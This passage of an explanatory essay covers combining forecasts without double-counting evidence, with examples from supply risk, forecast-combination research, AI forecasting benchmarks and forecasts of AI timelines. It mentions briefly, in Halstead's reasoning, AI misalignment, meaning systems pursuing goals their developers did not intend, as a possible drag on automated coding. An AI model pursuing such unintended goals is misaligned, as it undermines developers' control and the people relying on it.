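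If the analyst is still unsure how much of the trend the traders used, it is appropriate to average the estimates for each possibility, weighted by probability, because only one possibility can be true. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance that the traders used all of the trend, 30% that they used half and 20% that they used none. The combined estimate is then 0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 32% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 30%. The report to the client should give the 30%, the range from 25% to 40%, and the weights.

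That range assumes that the traders started from 8%. If they had a different rate in mind, their 25% implies a different amount of evidence about this supplier. The next table replaces the traders' starting rate with the client's 8%, which makes sense only if the 8% is the better estimate.

| Rate the traders started from | All of the trend used | Half used | None used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 44% | 52% |
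| 8% | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

Raising the starting rate from 8% to 15% changes the answer more than using all of the trend instead of half. The traders' starting rate is also easier to find out, since the analyst can ask which suppliers they had in mind. If the client would pay for a backup supplier at any risk above 20%, the overlap with the trend doesn't affect the decision as long as the traders started from 8%, but a starting rate of 15% might change it.

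### The case for holistic judgement

Many forecasters prefer to look at all the evidence and settle on a number. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a well-known case for something similar. It contrasts following a single model to its conclusion with weighing several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

GiveWell's main argument is that one bad input can ruin an explicit calculation. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, from ten propositions to which he gave probabilities of 50% to 80% each. Their product is between 0.1% and 11%. But if one of the ten probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the result is too high by a factor of tens of thousands. GiveWell adds that missing conditions and overestimated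 probabilities usually both make an unusual plan look better than it is. It also argues that successful forecasting systems generally avoid relying heavily on any one uncertain model.

The supplier forecast is less exposed to this, because no plausible error in a likelihood ratio of 2 could change it by a factor of thousands. It could still be wrong because it omits a relevant item. For example, nobody would have thought to include Muehlhauser's fruit in a formula for choosing restaurants.

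But holistic judgement can hide double-counting. In one of GiveWell's examples, a donor compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research on space colonization. Three of the points in favour of the vaccination charity are that it seems better run, experts seem to favour it, and such charities have a better record. The experts may well favour it because of that record and how well run it seems. If so, the donor has less evidence than three independent points would provide. The donor would probably not notice, since Enke and Zimmermann's participants often missed a much simpler overlap.

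GiveWell also defends its approach as a way to make good decisions, and says the approach often leaves the underlying probabilities undefined. That may be enough for choosing between two charities, but a client comparing the price of a backup supplier with the expected cost of losing the first one needs a numerical probability. GiveWell uses both styles, and values explicit models because they expose their assumptions and can lead to surprising conclusions.

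Explicit correction can still leave the final estimate to the expert. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, the analyst explains the calculation, and the expert chooses the original estimate, the corrected one, or something in between. The evidence table makes that choice easier to check. A trader who has just learned that the bank is calling in the supplier's loan has a good reason to go well above 30%. If the trader's reason is the lost customer, the 25% already accounts for it.

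## Tests of combined forecasts

When researchers have tested combined forecasts against real outcomes, the combination has usually beaten a typical single source, either because averaging cancels random errors or because the sources contribute different information. Most studies report only the total gain in accuracy, so readers have to infer its cause from the information available to each source.

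### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Most research on combining forecasts deals with quantities such as sales or economic growth. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of this research in *Forecast combinations*. In an early competition covering 1,001 data series, a simple average outperformed the individual forecasting methods. In a later competition called M4, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series. In theory, weights that allow for each source's accuracy and correlations should beat equal weights, but in practice they often don't. The economists Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle.

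The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights from short records. Suppose an analyst estimates Bates and Granger's weights for $N$ forecasters from their errors on $n$ past questions. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, the combined forecast's error variance will on average be

$$\frac{n-1}{n-N}$$

times what the true best weights would give. The table shows the resulting increase.

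| Past questions | 2 forecasters | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 27% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

With ten forecasters and 20 past questions, estimated weights only match the accuracy of a plain average if the true best weights would cut the average's error variance by 47%. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that estimated weights are often further from the best ones than equal weights are. The best weights can also change over time, which makes old records misleading.

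Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual way of producing combinations leaves accuracy tests with too little power to detect better weights, so the simple average looks as good as anything else. More efficient estimation avoids this problem where it is feasible. However, their example uses daily financial returns, and a client with five experts has far less data.

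Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. This result can be reconciled with the forecast combination puzzle because the weights require only a score for each expert, not estimates of the correlations between experts. For short records, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend either using equal weights or ignoring the correlations when estimating weights.

Equal weights also give too much influence to information that all the forecasters share, but competition can partly correct this. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters do best by exaggerating their private information and playing down shared information. Wang and colleagues report that this exaggeration makes the simple average more accurate.

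### Can combining halve the error?

Armstrong and Green claim in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* that combining forecasts within and across methods can reduce errors by as much as 50%. They counted only studies that tested many forecasts on data not used to build the method. They also asked other researchers to check their summaries, and got substantive replies about 69 of 90 papers. They dropped their citations of six papers as inessential when they could not agree with those papers' authors. Dropping them could bias the review slightly, although the checking was unusually thorough.

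The 50% is an upper figure ("as much as"), and correlated errors make it hard to reach. Averaging four equally good forecasts with independent errors would halve the typical error, according to the formula for a panel's effective number of experts. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of such forecasts would cut the typical error by only 29%, and with a correlation of 0.8, by only 11%.

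Larger gains are possible when the methods have opposite biases or when the single forecast used for comparison was poor. A client who averages the forecasts of three traders with much the same information should expect a gain far below 50%.

Even a well-informed crowd may add little to simple statistics. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of a simple statistical model for sports and 6% smaller for film takings. The sports model used home advantage and the teams' records. Adding the records to home advantage improved accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and the market, which also reflected whatever else bettors knew, improved it by another 0.4.

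### When people adjust a statistical forecast

People usually combine judgement and statistics by adjusting a computer's forecast, which *Forecasting* (2020) describes as the most frequent form of judgemental forecasting. It reports that practitioners see adjustment as a way of "completing" and "owning" forecasts that others have produced. They can have this motive even when they have no information beyond what the computer used.

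In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues published *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a study of more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes at four supply-chain companies. A computer produced a demand forecast for each product, which planners could then change. Their changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were optimistic.

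New information probably explains much of this pattern. A planner who knows about a coming promotion has a reason to make a large change, while one who moves a forecast by 2% may only be reacting to noise in recent sales. Consistent with this, *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which training people to gather and analyse information about the context improved their forecasts more than technical training alone. A client could therefore ask for a specific reason before accepting any change to a statistical forecast.

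Another option is to make the human and computer forecasts separately and then combine them. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 in *Chimeric forecasting* (2022). Each month from January to June 2021, they asked two crowds of generalists to forecast new US cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead. They added these forecasts to a combination of computer models. The human forecasts improved predictions of cases but made little difference for deaths.

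The human forecasters could use the same data as the models, along with their own experience and less structured information, so they may have added new information about cases. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so people may have had less to add to forecasts of deaths. But the study could not fully separate new information from the benefit of averaging in more forecasts, and six monthly rounds are a small sample.

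### Training forecasters to use base rates

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. *Better forecasting* reports that the project gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year for four years. Some learned probabilistic reasoning, including how to use reference classes and base rates. Others learned to develop scenarios by exploring assumptions, identifying what drives events, and considering best and worst cases.

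Both kinds of training improved Brier scores by about 10%, for example from 0.20 to 0.18. Since scenario training worked about as well, the result does not show that using base rates caused the improvement. The best forecasters tended to start from a base rate and then adjust for the details of the case, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways.

Zellner and colleagues report a more direct test of using past cases. Experts who listed similar past conflicts and rated how closely each resembled the current one predicted 46% of decisions correctly in eight conflicts, compared with 32% without the procedure. Like training, the procedure gave them no new information about the current case, so the gain came from better use of what they already knew.

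The project also gave extra weight to its best forecasters and extremized the pooled forecast, moving it further from 50%. For example, changing 70% to 85%, or 30% to 15%, roughly doubles the log-odds.

### What AI forecasters gain from pooling and searching

Language models can now answer the same kinds of forecasting questions. Researchers can rerun a model with one source of evidence removed, so they can tell new information from noise more easily than they can with people.

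*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. A language model searches the news and estimates a probability in each of ten independent runs. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the runs, searches for evidence to settle them, and changes the average only when it is highly confident. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%.

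The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with people. Each row is a separate comparison, so the gains cannot be added together.

| Change to the system | Score without it | Score with it | Likely reason for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the news | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | New information |
| Averaging ten runs instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | Less noise |
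| Letting a supervisor settle disagreements | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | Further searching |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | Less hedging |

Averaging may also have combined some information, since the runs did not all find the same articles. The supervisor's gain seems to depend on its searches, because a supervisor that only read the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than their plain average. On 64 live questions from August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

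Averaging can help even when no single model forecasts well. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant answer of 50% in an early test. The paper also describes a 2024 study in which the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people over three months. Correlated errors limit how much combining twelve models can improve on using one, as they do with human experts.

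### Combining AI forecasts with market prices

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Alur and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of their system's forecast and the market price was more accurate than either one alone.

| Questions | AI system | Market | Combination | Weight on the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
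| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 33% |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |

On the larger set, the combined forecast was the most accurate, even though the AI system was less accurate than the market price. The system's forecasts probably contained some information that the price did not reflect, though averaging could also help by moderating prices that were too extreme. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each forecast on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

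On the smaller set, the AI system already had the market price when it made its forecasts. Having the price improved its score, which was 0.085 without it. Averaging the new forecast with the same price counted the price twice, and the score got slightly worse. Double-counting should have this effect, though a difference that small on 76 questions could also be due to chance.

Many AI systems would forecast more accurately if they copied the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench data, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly worse and that none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. This comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the benchmark shows participants a price from ten days earlier. Even against the earlier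 price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying it.

ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own reasoning typically made their forecasts worse than the price they were given.

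The two strongest entries were a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters, who had also seen the market price, scored 0.083 on 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. Both entries beat the market in tests that did not correct for the other 525 entries. Dominus considers the lack of correction fair because others had singled out those two before the analysis.

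### How AI systems compare with the best people

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every AI model on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment used to compare them with newer AI forecasts grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

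Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, without their usual discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The objection is still reasonable, because a baseline from people working alone understates how well people can forecast if teams pool separate information.

Live contests provide newer human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals beat AI systems in four consecutive quarterly tests on the forecasting platform Metaculus up to mid-2025, three of them by a statistically significant margin. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Then, on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament,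 according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

An AI system won the Cup for the first time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the final result, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so this caution does not come from a rival.

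Some of the best AI systems reduce noise by combining models from several companies. Others look for new information. The startup Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled data. A system that relies mainly on market prices would add much less to a combined forecast. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, but the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, so averaging its forecasts with the market's would mostly count the market twice.

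### Questions that resolve too slowly or too rarely

Nearly all of these tests use questions that resolve within months and concern subjects with many past outcomes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench's resolved questions are concentrated at the shortest time horizons. A method can do well on such short-term questions by collecting recent news, which is much less useful for forecasting events decades away.

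Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists expect gradual improvement but think that AI is still behind superforecasters. Forecasting a chain of steps requires a conditional probability for every step after the first, so a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast a chain.

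The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament dealt more directly with rare harms. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. These results cover only near-term forecasts, and two groups can be equally accurate on those while disagreeing about the risk of catastrophe.

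It also takes many resolved questions to distinguish between small probabilities by their scores. Suppose each of many independent accidents has a 1% chance of happening, and one method forecasts 1% while another forecasts 3%. The better method's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 lower. It would take about 400 resolved questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error, or about 400 years of records if one question resolves each year.

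## Forecasts of AI capabilities

Many of the best-known forecasts of when AI will transform the economy rely on one another. Readers can check this by tracing the evidence behind each forecast, even though nobody can yet score the forecasts for accuracy.

### Ten forecasts from 2023

In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the economy as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Five came from explicit models and five from people's judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question.

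| Forecast | Type | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside-view model | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside-view model | 28% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Outside-view model | 16% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Outside-view model | 3% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside-view model | 3% | 25% | 2064 |
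| **Models combined** | | | **27%** | **2089** |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | Judgement | 40% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | Judgement | 23% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Judgement | 17% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Judgement | 12% | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers | Judgement | 8% | 40% | 2059 |
| **Judgements combined** | | | **57%** | **2045** |

Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system by comparison with nature. Its anchors range from about $10^{24}$ operations, the low estimate for a human brain over a lifetime, to $10^{52}$ for all of evolution. The model then extrapolates trends in prices, budgets and algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the computation required.

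The outside-view models use less detail. Davidson's semi-informative priors model uses the number of failed trials, the phase transitions model uses how often the economy has switched to a much better mode of production, and the insights-based model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries since 1945. The brain emulation model forecasts when the last of several technologies will arrive and treats their arrival dates as independent. Epoch AI objected that progress in one would probably speed up another. This would raise the chance that all of them are ready by a given year, as with the six steps of the office building.

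Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts with an arithmetic mean, because the models rest on competing assumptions, and combined the judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. The combined model forecast depends heavily on whose weights are used. One staff member gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight, and another gave it 14%. The models imply about a 41% chance by 2050 with only the first person's weights, and 16% with only the second's.

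Averaging the two medians, 2089 and 2045, would count the models in the first group twice, once directly and again through several forecasters in the second group who had used them. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model with new parameters, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Samotsvety, which selects its members partly for their results on Metaculus, had recently moved from outside-view models towards inside-view ones.

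Epoch AI described the models as roughly a source of priors and the judgements as posteriors. If so, moving from the models' 27% to the forecasters' 57% by 2050 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.6. The 57% is also higher than the figure from any of the five models, so no weighted average of them could produce it. The forecasters either had evidence that the models left out or would have put different numbers into them. New parameters alone moved Cotra's median from 2052 to 2040, and a change like that does not add a separate method.

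### When forecasters' inputs contradict their conclusions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how far people's answers about the parts of a model can differ from their answer about the whole. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-stage process that lasted four months. Participants worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

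In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put the XPT forecasters' answers into the Direct Approach, a model Epoch AI released in May 2023. The Direct Approach uses scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI needs. It then projects when spending, hardware and better algorithms will be enough to meet that requirement.

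| | Epoch AI's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from growth in spending, followed by progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's defaults extend past trends in both, while the tournament's forecasters expected sharp slowdowns in both. Some argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Even with these pessimistic inputs, the model's odds of transformative AI by 2070 are 29 times the odds the superforecasters gave directly and 10 times those the experts gave.

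The simplest explanation is that the forecasters rejected the model. Hadshar thinks this is very likely, based on their comments during the tournament. If they thought transformative AI by 2070 was impossible unless the model was right, the superforecasters' answers would fit a 7% chance that it is right (3.75/53), and the experts' answers would fit a 25% chance. If they thought transformative AI could also arrive by then in some other way, they must have trusted the model even less.

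Wording explains part of the gap. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. When asked instead about AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave 25%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" exists by 2060. Quoting one of these numbers without its definition could make the same group look either relaxed or alarmed.

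The tournament forecasts also did not fully match the model's inputs. Hadshar inferred algorithmic progress from a question about the efficiency of training image classifiers, and kept Epoch AI's default for the computing power that transformative AI requires because the tournament had no forecasts of it. A forecaster who thought the requirement was far higher than the default could have given the same spending forecasts and still expected no transformative AI by 2070.

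Finally, the direct answers were not very consistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 3% chance of the same level of growth by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. Experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% and 10%. About 36% of experts gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least one half, yet 61% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Inconsistencies of this size make the 3.75% imprecise, but they can't explain a gap between 3.75% and 53%.

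Differences between the people who answered the two sets of questions can't explain it either. When Hadshar used only the inputs of people who also completed the final survey, the model still gave about 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts.

The conflict also appears with Cotra's model, which gives about 35% by 2070 with superforecasters' inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. This result adds little evidence, because Cotra's model is similar to the Direct Approach and the inputs came from the same tournament.

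### Three anchors for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The group's model projects the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The model also requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

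Until August 2026, the group answered that question with METR's time horizons. That month, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added two more methods, and they call all three "anchors".

The first new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is $u_0$ today, $u_{AC}$ when the automated coder arrives, and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

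$$d \times \log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The next table starts from mid-August 2026 and replaces one input at a time with another figure the group mentions.

| Input changed | Months to automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
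| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The threshold is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that probably understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) implies that their total output has risen by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. But AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

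The doubling time is less certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. If employees exaggerate the gain by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is unaffected, but today's uplift is still overstated. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, so his estimate and Lifland's are not independent.

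The full model also allows the gain to speed up as AI takes over more kinds of coding, and derives the threshold instead of assuming it.

The revenue anchor relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship, allow for some slowing, and guess the company's annualized revenue when it first has an automated coder. They expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, down from tenfold. If it grows sixfold a year, a revenue guess that is wrong by a factor of three moves the forecast date by about seven months, so even a poor guess is tolerable.

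The group had earlier rejected this approach in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), preferring to extrapolate capabilities because nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become. Another suspects that much of the 2026 revenue came from pilot projects and from computing deals that the suppliers themselves financed.

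The third anchor is the time horizon at which an AI would count as an automated coder. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue, but the threshold is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that one judgement brings his forecast forward by about six months.

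Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last, and changing this assumption can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. For this reason, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that forecasting from uplift could give much narrower estimates. In the table above, though, varying only today's uplift within a plausible range moves the date by more than two and a half years.

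### How separate the anchors are

Each author weights the three anchors, and the group's model combines them as a mixture. All three give reasons to favour uplift, which gets the most weight. Its threshold is clearer than the others, and they expect its trend to stay closer to exponential than the time horizon's.

The three anchors gave similar dates, but a mixture does not become more confident when its parts agree. If each anchor gives a 50% chance by mid-2028, the mixture also gives 50%, whatever the weights. Kokotajlo was struck that the anchors had converged "independently" and manually made his own forecast slightly more confident.

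The estimates are independent only in a narrow sense. Kokotajlo guessed the parameters without first working out the dates they implied. This is a useful precaution, but the group concedes that its existing views may still have influenced the guesses. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

The three anchors also share much of their evidence, because they all track models from the same few companies. If coding agents become more useful, uplift rises, customers pay more, and the agents usually complete longer tasks. The revenue anchor takes its input from a capability index, and the uplift anchor uses a similar index to correct its doubling time. The results from all three then go into one projection of effective compute. If a chip shortage slowed the growth of effective compute, all three dates would be later.

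Suppose the error in each anchor's date has a standard deviation of 18 months and the errors have a correlation of 0.7 (both figures are invented). The three anchors together give as much information as 1.25 independent ones, by the formula for a panel of experts. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation only to 16 months, compared with 10 if they were independent.

The agreement between the three dates is still informative. Each threshold is a separate guess about what an automated coder would look like, and each series has its own measurement problems. If one of those guesses had been badly wrong, the dates would probably have been further apart. But the agreement is no evidence against shared errors, because these move all three dates by the same amount.

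Kokotajlo's fourth check compared actual progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. Progress had been running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and how the group combined them. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Because of this check, he moved his forecast one month earlier. The small adjustment seems right, because the check includes AI companies' revenue and research uplift, which he had already used. Uplift, the most heavily weighted anchor, is also well behind the scenario, partly because the group now thinks it started lower than they had assumed.

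### From the model to the forecast

The forecasters then adjust the mixture for what it omits. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for unknown problems. He would get about the same figures by assuming a one-in-eight chance that the model is wrong in a way that delays the automated coder beyond 2035.

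Halstead also considered whether AI systems' poor judgement or misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) might hold back automated coding. He noted that these problems have already reduced uplift, so the trend should include their effect. He argued that they would cause further delay only if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill. This is a good way to avoid double-counting. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown problems and a possible shortage of training data, but by less than he had for *AI 2027*, because the newer model is better tested.

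All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project clarified this in August, after finding that its forecasters had not been treating slowdowns consistently. An unconditional forecast also has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. For example, suppose the probability of an automated coder by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would reduce that probability to 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%.

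In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were a faster trend in METR's data and new models that continued it. In August the medians moved only slightly earlier.

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published a further update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. The update was partly a reaction to METR's report on the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also gave new predictions after that report.

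In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing for months.

His question is partly about double-counting. A forecaster who had already taken the companies' claims into account should update only because the claims are now more credible. Suppose the milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 if Anthropic's account is accurate and a 10% chance if it is not. If METR's report raises a forecaster's trust in the account from 60% to 90%, the forecast should rise from 28% to 37%. If two forecasters both update after reading the report, their updates count as only one new piece of evidence.

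### What a record of underestimates justifies

The speed of AI progress has recently surprised many forecasters. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. They also expected the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 before the tournament closed, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. More recently, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast in mid-January how long METR's time horizon would be at the end of the year, and by early March the forecast was clearly too low.

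Forecasters have also predicted advances too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, and China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030 when his own model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

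A single surprising miss is also easy to overrate. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance to each of 38 independent events (the number of questions in the tournament's near-term accuracy report), there is a 59% chance that at least one will happen. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but according to Longterm Wiki, experts in the field were 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. That is a reason to give AI experts more weight on similar questions. However, benchmark results share common causes, so misses on several benchmarks may be little more evidence against a forecaster than a miss on one.

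The track record justifies raising forecasts of benchmark scores and spending, unless the forecasters have already raised them. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, have revised their doubling times and thresholds in response to faster progress. A reader who moves their new dates even earlier because the old ones were too late may be counting that progress twice.

The implications of the misses for transformative AI are less clear. In the Direct Approach, replacing the superforecasters' inputs with Epoch AI's higher defaults raises the chance of transformative AI by 2070 from 53% to 76%, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. Multiplying the odds in the superforecasters' direct forecast by the same factor raises it from 3.75% to about 10%. If they instead thought the model had a 7% chance of being right and saw no other route to transformative AI, their forecast would rise only to 5.4%.

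Correcting their forecasts of spending and algorithms therefore closes only a small part of the gap. The rest depends on whether that much computing power would be enough, and whether such AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year. Faster progress on benchmarks is some evidence that the computing power would be enough, but much weaker evidence that the economy would grow that fast.

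## Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

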